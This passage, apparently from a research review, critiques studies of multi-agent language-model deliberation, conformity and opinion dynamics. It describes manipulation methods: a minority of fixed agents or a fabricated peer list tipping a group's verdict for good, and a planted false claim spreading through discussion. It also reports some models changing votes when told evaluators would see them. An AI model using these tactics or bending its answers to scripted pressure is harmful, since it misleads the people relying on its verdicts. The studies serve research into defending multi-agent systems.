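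Todorov and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to take the majority of the five first votes in each dilemma and measure how far those verdicts are from people's. A distance near 0.315 would mean that the debate added nothing to a simple vote count, while a distance near 0.209 would mean that the debate caused the increase. A result in between would mean that the vote count and the debate both contributed.

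The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the effect that a majority of the models' first votes would have given on species. It could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1, depending on how the votes overlapped in dilemmas where they weren't unanimous. If the five models had voted independently, each at its own rate, the effect would have been about 0.93, almost as high as the 0.95 they reached through debate. But their first votes on species were unanimous in 45% of dilemmas, while about 31% would be expected if they had voted independently.

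Todorov and colleagues attribute the extreme verdicts largely to minorities switching to the majority's view. But when only the minority switches, the group reaches the same verdict that a count of the first votes would have given, so the debate changes the joint verdict only when the first majority loses.

Some debates must have reversed the initial majority. Averaged over the five models, agents changed their votes in 21.7% of cases but started in the minority in only 18.7%, so some agents in the majority must have changed sides. Too few debates ended without agreement to account for all of these changes. Debate therefore had some effect of its own, but the paper doesn't show whether the reversals moved the group's judgements closer to people's or further away. The researchers stored all the votes, so they could run the control without new debates.

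### Distance from people is not moral error

Like Todorov and colleagues, Awad and colleagues don't treat human preferences as a moral standard. They write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They also point out that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries.

They also compare their results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed for self-driving cars in 2017. One rule gives human life priority over animal life. The group of agents came close to following it, with an effect of 0.95, but its distance from people grew most on species. Another rule forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age. An agent that obeyed it perfectly would have an effect of 0 for age and be about 0.5 away from people.

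People may not endorse the preferences that the Moral Machine attributes to them. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the US and the UK how self-driving cars should behave. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Gender is the factor on which debate brought the agents closest to the Moral Machine data, but it did so by moving them from near indifference to a mild preference for women, which Bigman and Gray's results suggest is away from what most people want.

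Wording may explain part of this result. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues point out that the first two options mentioned killing while the equal-treatment option didn't. Bigman and Gray had already tried a different wording, and 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

Awad and colleagues also had data from more than 585,000 visitors who used sliders to state how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most of the strong preferences from the dilemmas, including the one for saving the young, also appeared in the slider answers. The exception was social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often wanted equal treatment when asked directly. The agents' preference for high-status characters fell from 0.33 to 0.18 over the debate. This brought them closer to what those visitors said they wanted,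 although it is a move away from people on the distance measure.

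## Agents speaking for different stakeholders, and what discussion leaves out

The five models in the self-driving-car debates all judged as outsiders. A developer can instead have each agent speak for someone with a stake in the decision, such as a patient or a hospital manager. The role can change an agent's verdict before any discussion begins.

### How far a role moves the verdict

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, tested this on 131 relationship disputes on which people were evenly divided. The disputes came from Scruples, a collection of "Am I the Asshole" posts with human votes on who was in the wrong. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick rated each dispute from 1 (the poster is clearly to blame) to 5 (the other person is), either as an outsider or in the role of one of the two people.

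| Judging as | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The author | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The other party | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame away from whoever they were playing, and the ratings from the two sides ended up about 1.5 points apart on a scale four points wide. Averaging these ratings doesn't reliably reproduce the outsider's verdict. Llama's average is about 3.1, close to neutral, although as an outsider it leaned towards blaming the author. But Llama's rating moved by about as much when the researchers just reversed the order of the two options.

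Liu and colleagues also created 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Politics and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most, and libertarian-left ones least. On average, though, every group of GPT-4o personas leaned towards blaming the author, while Qwen3 more often blamed the other party. A panel of varied personas running on one model can therefore share a bias that would show up in a comparison with a second model.

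Pairs of personas that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds. In the abstract of an early version, Liu and colleagues credited liberal and open-minded personas with higher "consensus and win rates". In the corrected abstract they claim only higher consensus, and they add in the text that personas with high consensus rates tended to be more easily persuaded. Some of the apparent persuasiveness may therefore have been readiness to give way. The win rate was also an odd measure, because an agent "won" if it ended with its initial answer, so both agents could win a deadlocked debate.

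Swapping who spoke first made no significant difference to how often these pairs agreed. GPT-4.1 followed the first speaker in the Reddit debates, but here both agents had already rated the dispute before reading anything from the other. This difference supports the idea that GPT-4.1 followed the first speaker because it hadn't yet committed to a judgement.

Agents may also argue some assigned sides better than others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models debating before a judge were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs.

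### Three roles and one proposal

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had agents negotiate, with one speaking for the person making the decision, another for the person most affected, and another for a third party. Cooper and Velásquez prompted each agent to tell the dilemma as a story, describing who it was, who else had a stake, what each option would lead to, what remained uncertain, and finally what it would do.

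The five dilemmas concerned hospital allocation, a whistleblower at a drug company, an ageing parent, a self-driving-car engineer and a research volunteer. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-4o each played out every dilemma ten times, for 100 debates in total. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, acted as moderator. Cooper and Velásquez compared four designs:

| Design | Debates in which all three agents agreed |
|---|---|
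| Agents choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may propose new actions, and the moderator looks for a synthesis | 9% |
| The moderator returns a synthesis, which agents accept, accept with changes or reject | 0% |
| The moderator works the changes into a new proposal, which agents accept or reject | 95% |

Under the second design, agents proposed new actions in 73% of their final answers, and the moderator could build a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates, but the agents didn't settle on one by themselves. When the moderator showed them the synthesis in the third design, at least two of the three agents agreed in every debate and none rejected it. Still, no debate reached full agreement, because every agent wanted a different change.

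Of the 82 debates that reached the final vote, 78 (95%) ended unanimously. Another 18 produced no synthesis to vote on, so the vote was unanimous in 78% of the 100 debates that Cooper and Velásquez set out to run.

Cooper and Velásquez attribute the jump from 0% to 95% to the moderator meeting the agents' objections. But the final design also removed the option to accept with changes, so an agent that mostly liked the proposal could no longer ask for more and would presumably vote yes. No agent had rejected the first synthesis, so a yes-or-no vote on that unchanged text might have passed nearly as often. They don't report such a vote, so it is unclear how much the revisions contributed.

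### Zero rejections and four refusals

Cooper and Velásquez report that outright rejection fell to 0%, but they also discuss "residual rejections" from a different ballot. The 0% comes from the third design, in which an unhappy agent could accept with changes. In the forced yes-or-no vote, four of the 246 votes were rejections.

All four refusals came from debates run on GPT-5.4 nano, three about the whistleblower and one about the self-driving car. Four debates failed to reach unanimity, so each must have had one refusal and ended two to one. The refusing agents spoke for a senior colleague in the whistleblower case and a future pedestrian in the car case. According to Cooper and Velásquez, meeting another party's request had directly damaged these parties' interests. A majority rule would have passed all four proposals over the agents' objections.

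The claims about a second set of dilemmas are harder to reconcile. Cooper and Velásquez ran 60 debates on everyday dilemmas with GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 22 debates the agents agreed before a vote was needed, and 35 of the remaining 38 ended in a unanimous vote. That makes 57 out of 60, but they report "100% combined convergence" with no rejected proposals. This would make sense if two votes out of three counted as convergence. The 100% figure would then leave out up to three outvoted stakeholders, even though they argue for the final vote on the grounds that it makes refusals visible.

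### A moderator with no vote

The three agents have equal standing with one another, but not with the moderator. The moderator has no vote and can't overrule anyone, but it writes the only proposal on the ballot. The agents can reject that proposal but can't put a different one to a vote. The moderator also decides what counts as meeting an agent's objection.

To check whether the result depended on the moderator, Cooper and Velásquez reran the GPT-5.4 nano debates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator instead of GPT-4o mini. The overall rate of unanimous votes barely changed, at 88% compared with 90%, but the results for individual dilemmas changed more. Only four of the ten hospital debates reached a vote with GPT-4o mini moderating, whereas all ten reached a vote and passed with Claude. On the self-driving car, unanimous votes fell from nine in ten to six in ten. Ten debates per dilemma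 is too few to measure the moderator's influence precisely, but it was greater than the overall rate suggests.

The 95% figure looks unusually high compared with the results of a further test in the paper's appendix. On 30 more everyday dilemmas, again with Claude moderating, agents using the storytelling prompt agreed unanimously in 52% of debates, compared with 63% for agents told simply to think step by step. This result, which Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge, suggests that the storytelling prompt isn't what leads the agents to agree.

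### Facts that nobody repeats

An agent speaking for one party will often know things that the others don't, which is a good reason to let them talk. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested whether such knowledge survives the conversation. They used 710 Scruples disputes on which people disagreed, along with 1,044 news stories, and followed each fact through three rounds of discussion:

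1. GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements, about 12 per dispute, and marked those that could affect the verdict as critical.
2. It sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each representing what one person might plausibly know.
3. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, to the question "Is the author wrong?" It wrote a post defending that answer and mentioning all its facts.
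4. In each later round, the agent read other agents' posts and rewrote its own. The prompt told it to keep its facts as far as possible and allowed it to change its answer.
5. After every round, GPT-5 listed the facts that each post still contained and the answer it supported.

The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned in the moral disputes when all agents could read each other's posts.

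| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 60% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% | 78% |

When GPT-4.1 agents could read only a few neighbours' posts, the group lost up to 65% of the critical facts. The paper's main figure, a 72% loss, comes from the news stories.

Rewriting alone explains only part of this loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents that revised their posts without reading anyone else's lost about 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion. The facts that survived also tended to be more general. GPT-5 judged that in 64.5% of the moral disputes, the facts remaining anywhere in the group by round three would seriously mislead a reader. Human checkers agreed with GPT-5's choice of critical facts about 77% of the time, but Wan and colleagues report no such check on its judgements of what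 would mislead.

The design makes this loss easier than in most of the earlier experiments. From round one on, the prompt gave each agent its own previous post and the other posts it was allowed to read, but not its original facts. Once a detail was missing from every post, no agent could look it up again. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit debates, every agent had the whole story throughout, so agents could still have used a fact even if they had stopped mentioning it. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared list of evidence, which would fix the problem in their set-up fairly directly.

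On the news stories, a group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%. When GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen each discussed the stories only with copies of itself, they kept between 53% and 56% on average, depending on which agents could read which others' messages. Most of the first group's advantage may therefore have come from including models that drop fewer facts, and little from mixing them.

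Agents with a stake may also introduce false information. In another test on the news stories, Wan and colleagues gave one agent a made-up claim and the opposite answer to the other agents. The claim appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had identified every such claim as false when given the full article. The rate for critical facts fell to 19.3%, from 32.2% for news stories when no agent was malicious. The paper instead compares the 19.3% with 46.5%, its figure for moral disputes, so the false claim did less additional damage than the paper suggests.

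### How the positions narrow

To measure disagreement, Wan and colleagues use *entropy*. If p is the share of agents answering yes, it is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.69 for an even two-way split, 0.38 for a split of seven to one, and 0 for unanimity. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it fell steadily each round. A prompt telling agents to stick to their original views kept entropy much higher but hardly changed how many facts survived, so agents can evidently go on disagreeing while losing most of the facts at issue.

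Wan and colleagues also asked each model for its own answer and compared that with the majority answer of its group. On moral disputes the two answers matched in 66% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on whose messages each agent could read. Unrelated yes-or-no answers would match about half the time if yes and no were equally common. The agents had started from assigned positions, so the discussion seems to have moved them back towards the model's own answer.

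Wan and colleagues interpret this as groups following the model's prior opinion instead of weighing the evidence. However, the model gave its own answer after reading the complete story, so a group that pooled its scattered facts perfectly should reach the same answer and score 100% on this measure. The match rate doesn't show whether a group fell back on the model's habits or put the story together. The loss of facts makes the first explanation more plausible, but doesn't establish it.

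### Disputes on which people nearly all agree

Most Scruples disputes have no accepted answer, so Wan and colleagues selected 100 on which more than 45 people had voted, almost all of them the same way. Of the disputes that a single model judged correctly when it had the full story, the majority in a group of agents got 19.2% wrong.

That percentage can't describe a single run of all 100 disputes, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases. It may cover only the disputes that the single model got right, but the paper doesn't give the exact count.

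Wan and colleagues blame the errors on lost facts. The test can't show this, because it included only cases the single model had judged correctly, so any second attempt could only match that result or do worse. If the agents started as they did in the main experiment, they also had incomplete information, and some had been told to defend the wrong answer. Having the same agents revise their posts without reading one another's, as in the news test, would show how many of the errors came from the discussion. The result does show that splitting a clear case among agents and letting them discuss it can produce a verdict that nearly everyone would reject.

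### What a verdict could keep

In one dispute that Wan and colleagues printed, a woman and her boyfriend had each paid about $1,000 for a trip abroad, but his passport had expired. She had reminded him several times to renew it, and she planned to say nothing more and go alone if he missed the deadline. A group of GPT-4.1 agents discussed whether she was wrong.

One agent first answered that the woman was wrong, citing six facts and arguing that a partner should help instead of letting the other fail. By round three it had adopted the majority view that she wasn't wrong, and it mentioned only two of its original facts, plus one it had picked up from the other agents. It no longer mentioned how long the passport had been out of date or that the couple had argued about it.

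The paper puts this agent's retention at 28.6%, or two facts out of seven. The formula divides the facts an agent kept by all the facts it was given or later mentioned, so the seven are its original six plus the new one. An agent that kept all six and learned six more would score only 50%. Because an agent's score falls when it learns from others, the group-level figures in the table above are a better guide.

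If the group reported only its joint verdict on this dispute, it would tell the woman "she isn't wrong". That would leave out a reservation from the agent that changed sides. In its last post, that agent still thought one final, clearly worded warning would be better, because the trip mattered to both people. This is probably the most useful thing the group could tell the woman, since she was asking before the deadline and one more conversation might save the holiday.

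Whether she would hear about it depends on the form of the ballot. In the yes-or-no vote that Cooper and Velásquez used, this agent would probably have voted yes, leaving no record of its reservation. Under their previous design, it could have accepted with a change, that he be reminded once more. That design produced no unanimous verdicts, compared with 95% for the yes-or-no vote, but on a dispute like this one it would preserve more of what the agents thought.

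A fuller record of the passport verdict would include the majority answer, which agent initially disagreed, what change it still wanted, and which facts were lost during the discussion. If the agent had refused outright, the record would also give its reason. Cooper and Velásquez propose sending refusals like the senior colleague's to a human, who can decide whether the objection is serious enough to stop the proposal. The human would need to remember that a language model was guessing what the colleague would say. Cooper and Velásquez also warn that agreement among such agents "is not stakeholder consent".

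The simulated ethics committee on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog stores every prompt, reply and final vote, so anyone can replay the meeting. A full transcript is long, but people can use it to check the summary. Of the 126 final votes by storytelling agents in Cooper and Velásquez's appendix test, only five were clear refusals. Another 12 contained no clear yes or no, and the researchers counted them as non-refusals. Even a careful list of refusals would miss an agent that voted yes but still disagreed.

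## Large populations of agents that see one another's opinions

Most of the groups described so far had only a few agents, which gave one another reasons. AI agents also interact in much larger numbers, for example on the website Moltbook. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when dozens of copies of a model see one another's opinions but no reasons. They explain the results with a theory physicists developed for magnets.

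### Fifty copies and two opinions

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposed opinions, such as "rehabilitative justice" and "punitive justice". Most pairs were political or social, but six were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". Seven of the models were from the open Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The other two were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls "Gemini" and "ChatGPT". None of the models reasoned at length before answering.

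A typical run had 50 copies of one model:

1. The researchers give each copy one of the two opinions, and choose how many start on each side.
2. A program picks one agent at random and shows it the other 49, each with a random name and an opinion, in shuffled order.
3. The agent replies with the opinion it wants to support and nothing else.
4. The program repeats this with another randomly chosen agent, many times over.

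The agent doesn't see its own earlier opinion, so inertia can't affect its answer. Persuasion can't either, because the list contains no reasons.

Gemma 3 27B gave the clearest example, on the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the 50 agents started evenly divided, they always ended up supporting gender self-identification. When 35 of them started out supporting biological sex classification, nearly all the agents ended up agreeing, in some runs on one opinion and in some on the other. When 45 started out supporting it, virtually every run ended with biological sex classification.

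On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when most agents had started out supporting fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the gender pair either. The outcome therefore depends on both the model and the question.

### How a majority holds a group against its leaning

Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the balance between them, which is the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly divided, and −1 if everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m. Almost all the results fitted one formula:

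P(m) = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. When β is zero, the agent answers at random, and when β is high, it nearly always sides with the majority. The number h is the model's own leaning, which is positive if the model favours A. A leaning of 0.1 has the same effect on an agent as 5% of the group moving from B to A.

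As a made-up example, take β = 2 and h = 0.1:

| Share of the group supporting A | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% |

Below 40%, the next agent is less likely to choose A than the group's present share would suggest, so support for A shrinks. Above 40%, it grows. The group stops moving when the chance of choosing A equals the share already supporting it. A share of P corresponds to a balance of 2P − 1, so the resting points are the solutions of

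m = tanh[β(m + h)]

The example has three solutions. At m = 0.97, nearly everyone supports A. At m = −0.93, about 48 agents out of 50 support B, although the model leans towards A. The solution in between, m = −0.20, is the 40% dividing point, and any small shift away from it pushes the group further away.

A strong enough leaning removes the stuck state. To find how strong, imagine plotting both sides of the equation against m. The left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is the S-curve. The resting points are where they cross. As h increases, the two lower crossings move together, merge and vanish. At the moment they merge, the curve only touches the line, so it must have the same slope. The slope of the curve at a crossing is β(1 − m²), which gives

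β(1 − m²) = 1, and so m = −s, where s = √(1 − 1/β)

The negative solution is the relevant one because the group is stuck on B. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to the resting-point equation gives artanh(m) = β(m + h). Putting in m = −s and solving for h gives the boundary:

h_c = s − artanh(s)/β

A group can stay stuck against its leaning only if the leaning is weaker than h_c. For β = 2, s is 0.71 and h_c is about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steep enough to cross the line three times, so no stuck state exists.

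The table gives the boundary for several values of β. The last column gives the corresponding behaviour, calculated from the formula for P(m) with m = 0.

| Pull of the majority (β) | Boundary (h_c) | How often an agent at the boundary picks its favoured opinion when the others are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

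If agents have only a weak tendency to follow the majority, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members like less only when they barely prefer the other. When that tendency is strong, the group can settle even on an opinion that its members would almost never choose if their peers were evenly divided.

The derivation leaves out chance, which matters less in larger groups. In a group of 50, a run of unlikely answers could eventually move the group past the dividing point, so the stuck state lasts a long time but is not permanent.

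### How often real models can get stuck

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. To test the boundary of this region, De Marzo and colleagues ran ten simulations on each of 20 random pairs per model, with 95% of the agents starting on the side that the model disfavoured. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

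The shares are less certain than the S-curve. When the researchers tried five wordings of the prompt, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that rewording the prompt could move a pair into or out of the region.

Group size made less difference. Between 20 and 500 agents, the pull stayed the same or rose slightly while the leaning weakened, so large groups should get stuck at least as easily as groups of 50. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also reports little effect of size. Its GPT-4o-mini agents conformed at a rate of 55% to 65% in groups of 10 to 40, with no clear trend. But most of them were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the rate itself is weak evidence of how they would behave without that instruction.

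The prompt may also make stuck groups look more stable than they are. The version De Marzo and colleagues print never names the two opinions, so an agent learns them only from the list. If all 49 others support B, the list doesn't mention A. An agent could still guess the missing option, but the program discards any reply that doesn't match one of the two. In the made-up example, the formula gives an agent facing unanimous opposition a 3% chance of choosing A. The true chance could be close to zero because the agent doesn't know A is an option. Naming both opinions in the prompt would fix this.

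### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group *misaligned* when it settles on the opposite of its members' leaning, and they conclude that aligning each model individually doesn't guarantee an aligned population. But h measures which opinion a model favours, and the model may favour the wrong one. If a model leaned towards punitive justice, a group of its copies that settled on rehabilitative justice would count as misaligned, and vice versa. The label also applies to choices such as cats or dogs, where neither answer is a moral failure.

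They also estimated each leaning from prompts that listed other agents' opinions. The paper claims that each agent would behave well if questioned alone, but doesn't report a test of this.

The result still matters to a developer who has checked a model's moral verdicts one at a time. Fifty copies of that model could settle on a verdict that those checks would not have predicted, and the verdict could depend on which copies happened to start with which opinions.

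### A temporary bloc with a lasting effect

Someone could also push a group past its dividing point on purpose. De Marzo and colleagues added fixed agents, which always support the same opinion, to a group of ordinary ones. If z is the number of fixed agents supporting B for each ordinary agent, the ordinary agents see a balance of (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m. Their resting points become the solutions of

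m = tanh[β((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)]

In the made-up example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, suppose nearly all of 50 agents support A. The equation predicts that 15 fixed agents are enough to remove that resting point and move the group to B. If the fixed agents then leave, the group stays at B because h is below the boundary of 0.27. If h were 0.3, about 27 fixed agents would be needed, and the group would return to A once they left.

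The experiments showed the same contrast. When 35 fixed agents joined 50 Gemma agents, the group moved to biological sex classification and stayed there after the fixed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents had only a temporary effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some opinion pairs, fixed agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to cause a lasting change. The ordinary agents have no memory of the fixed ones, but the change can last because they continue to see one another's new opinions.

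In another experiment, the researchers raised and lowered the number of fixed agents in small steps. The group switched sides at different points on the way up and on the way down, an effect called *hysteresis*. But after each step, they allowed only 50 updates before measuring the balance over another 25. If an update means one agent answering, as in the main experiment, the average agent answered only about one and a half times before the next change. Part of the gap between the two switching points might then be due to delay, so the experiment in which the fixed agents left is stronger evidence of a lasting state.

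The same weakness could affect a single agent if someone showed it a made-up list in which most of its peers support an opinion.

### Minorities that give reasons

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, tested how persistent minorities affect groups that did exchange reasons. Their 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.2, discussed four policies for ten rounds. Each agent rated its agreement from −2 to 2, explained its rating, and read everyone else's ratings and explanations. It also saw its own previous answer and could move by only one point per round. The persistent minority consisted of up to ten fixed agents that always answered 2. The ordinary agents started between −1 and 1.

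The table shows how far the average ordinary agent moved towards "strongly agree".

| Policy | No fixed agents | 2 fixed | 6 fixed | 10 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration rules | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 1.92 |

Ten fixed agents, a fifth of the group, brought the others close to the maximum on three of the four topics. But on those topics, agents moved 35% to 41% as far without any fixed agents. On climate change, the other agents moved less with two fixed agents than with none. The drift without fixed agents might occur because the model favours these policies, or because the agents tend to agree with whatever statement they are discussing. Berjawi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with fixed agents that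 strongly disagree, which would help separate the minority's influence from the drift.

Berjawi and colleagues also conclude that language-based discussion amplifies a minority's influence more than a classical model of opinion would predict. They compare it with the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, in which each agent repeatedly averages its neighbours' opinions with its own starting opinion. With ten fixed agents, this model predicted a shift of 0.47. However, they gave the starting opinion half the weight in every round, whereas the Llama agents saw only their latest opinion. If the agents in the classical model averaged only their neighbours' opinions, ten rounds would move them by about 1.8, which is more than the Llama agents moved on AI safety and about as much as on the other topics. The apparent amplification could therefore come from the weight the researchers chose.

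*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4o as a neutral listener in about 2,600 debates on five issues, including universal basic income and the death penalty. Three times in each debate, the listener named the debater it found most persuasive. When two debaters faced one and all three ran on models of equal strength, it chose someone from the larger side roughly 63% of the time.

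The listener was choosing one debater out of three, so picking at random would favour the larger side 67% of the time. Choi, Kim and colleagues describe the result as conformity to the majority, but at two against one, the larger side seems to have had no advantage beyond having more debaters to choose from.

The strength of the debaters' models mattered more. When one debater on a larger model faced two on a smaller model from the same company, GPT-4o chose the single debater about 62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The larger model plausibly made better arguments, which would make this persuasion rather than conformity. Newer models have since replaced all the ones the debaters used, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet.

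Conversation and memory can also change agents in ways that a choice between two opinions doesn't capture. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, gave models yes-or-no questions about their character before and after three-player games of cooperation and betrayal. Llama 3.3's agreement that the ends justify the means rose by 10 percentage points after games with ordinary opponents, and by 31 points when one opponent was instructed to win by any means and the other to value cooperation. Qwen2.5's agreement fell by 7 points in both cases, so opponents that shift one model towards this view may not do the same to another.

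### Does randomness protect a group?

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) used nearly the same equation for groups of 3 to 11 agents, adding a term for the chance fluctuations that matter in small groups. In one task, the agents decided whether Jane or John should do a job such as arranging food or coordinating security. They saw one another's choices, but no reasons, and then chose again.

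At low temperature, which makes answers less random, even a weak bias led to near-unanimity within a few rounds. Higher temperatures weakened the consensus. This change is gradual in a small group, though in theory it would have a sharp boundary in an infinitely large one.

At low temperature, agents can become unanimous without influencing one another, because copies of the same model with little randomness give the same answer to the same question. Okawa estimated how strongly each model followed its peers in the Jane and John task. The estimates for the GPT models were negative, meaning that they tended to move away from the majority, yet GPT-4.1 nano groups also became nearly unanimous at low temperature. At least some of that agreement probably came from the agents being identical rather than from conformity.

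Okawa's theory also assumes that the majority's pull on an agent is inversely proportional to temperature and grows with the number of peers the agent sees. If so, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should cut the pull to a fifth, and going from 20 agents to 500 should make it about 26 times stronger. De Marzo and colleagues tried both changes, and neither made much difference. Temperature may have mattered so little because most of the randomness in their experiment came from shuffling the order of the list. A developer therefore can't count on a higher temperature to stop agents from following the majority.

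### Mixing different models

Okawa's other remedy is to combine different models. In groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, Okawa pushed the agents towards one answer or the other by varying amounts. Groups that used only one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) ended with average balances between −0.7 and 0.5. Groups that mixed the models ended between −0.5 and 0.2.

That narrower range doesn't necessarily mean the mixed agents influenced one another less. The range for identical groups combines three models with different biases, so its ends come from the most extreme models. A mixed group would usually fall in between even if its members ignored one another. A better test would compare the mixed group with the models' separate answers, pooled in the same proportions. In Okawa's more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging chatbot answers, the mixed groups contained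 copies of one model at different temperatures, so they don't test this remedy.

The mean-field equation can show what mixing models might achieve if its right-hand side is replaced with the average of the models' separate curves. Suppose half the agents have a leaning of 0.1 towards A and the other half have the same leaning towards B, all with β = 2. The group as a whole then has no bias towards either side, but its members still conform, and about 98% of them end up on one side, usually the one that started ahead.

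If the leanings were 0.5 in each direction, the group would remain evenly divided, but each model would have to choose its own side 88% of the time when its peers were split. Models seldom differ that much. De Marzo and colleagues found that most models leaned the same way on most topics, especially models from the same family. Mixing models may not improve the verdict either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debates between different models did not reliably produce better answers.

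Choosing models that follow the majority less could do more to prevent a group from getting stuck. If half the agents in the original example kept the leaning of 0.1 but had a β of only 0.5, the stuck state would disappear, and the group would settle with about 81% supporting A from any starting point. However, those agents would choose more randomly, picking A only 52% of the time when their peers were evenly divided. The most capable models may be poorly suited to this approach. In all three families where De Marzo and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model usually followed the majority more closely, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5.

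## Testing whether an agent gives way to a unanimous group

In a live discussion, the other agents' answers vary from run to run, which makes it hard to measure how one agent responds to a given amount of opposition. Researchers can instead script those answers and test a single agent. The method comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s.

### Asch's lines

Asch showed a group a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone answered aloud, and all but one were actors. On most of the 18 trials, the actors named the same wrong line before the real participant spoke. Participants gave the actors' answer on about 32% of those trials. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that 30% of participants answered wrongly on at least half of them, and that three actors were enough to produce the full effect. When one actor gave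 the correct answer, the rate of conformity fell to about 5.5%.

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under *informational influence*, people treat the others' answers as evidence about which line is correct. Under *normative influence*, they want to be accepted or avoid conflict, so they may name line B while still believing the answer is line C. Asch's participants conformed more when the lines were closer in length, which fits informational influence, because an unsure person has more to learn from others.

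The script is easy to use with models. A model receives its peers' answers as text, so a scripted answer looks the same to it as a live one. Researchers can also ask the model the same question alone and with peers, in a fresh conversation each time, whereas a person would remember their first answer.

It is harder to give models a task as obvious as Asch's. *LLMs Trust Their Own* drew his lines as rows of equals signs, and the smallest models matched only 48% of them correctly on their own. Researchers therefore usually count only the questions that a model has answered correctly alone.

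Researchers disagree about whether normative influence carries over to language models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, write that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in these models. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested for normative influence by changing who would see the model's vote. They told six models that a meeting of 20 would choose a banana or an apple to display in a room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other members preferred the other.

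Four of the six models switched to the others' fruit more often when the prompt said the ballot was named than when it said the ballot was anonymous. The others' opinions were identical in both versions, so the difference can't come from the models treating them as better evidence. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but it switched much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B responded to neither.

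These results show that some models, like people, change their votes when others will see them, but not that the models want acceptance. A model might be continuing the story by doing what a cautious employee would do, or it might take the mention of evaluation as a hint to agree. The prompt also assigned the model its preference, so the model had less to give up than if it had reached its own verdict.

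### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, an early conformity benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about logic and language. The tested model answers after six scripted peers, under five protocols. The last column gives the share of correct solo answers that became wrong, averaged over the largest model from each of five series.

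| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers on the final question | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
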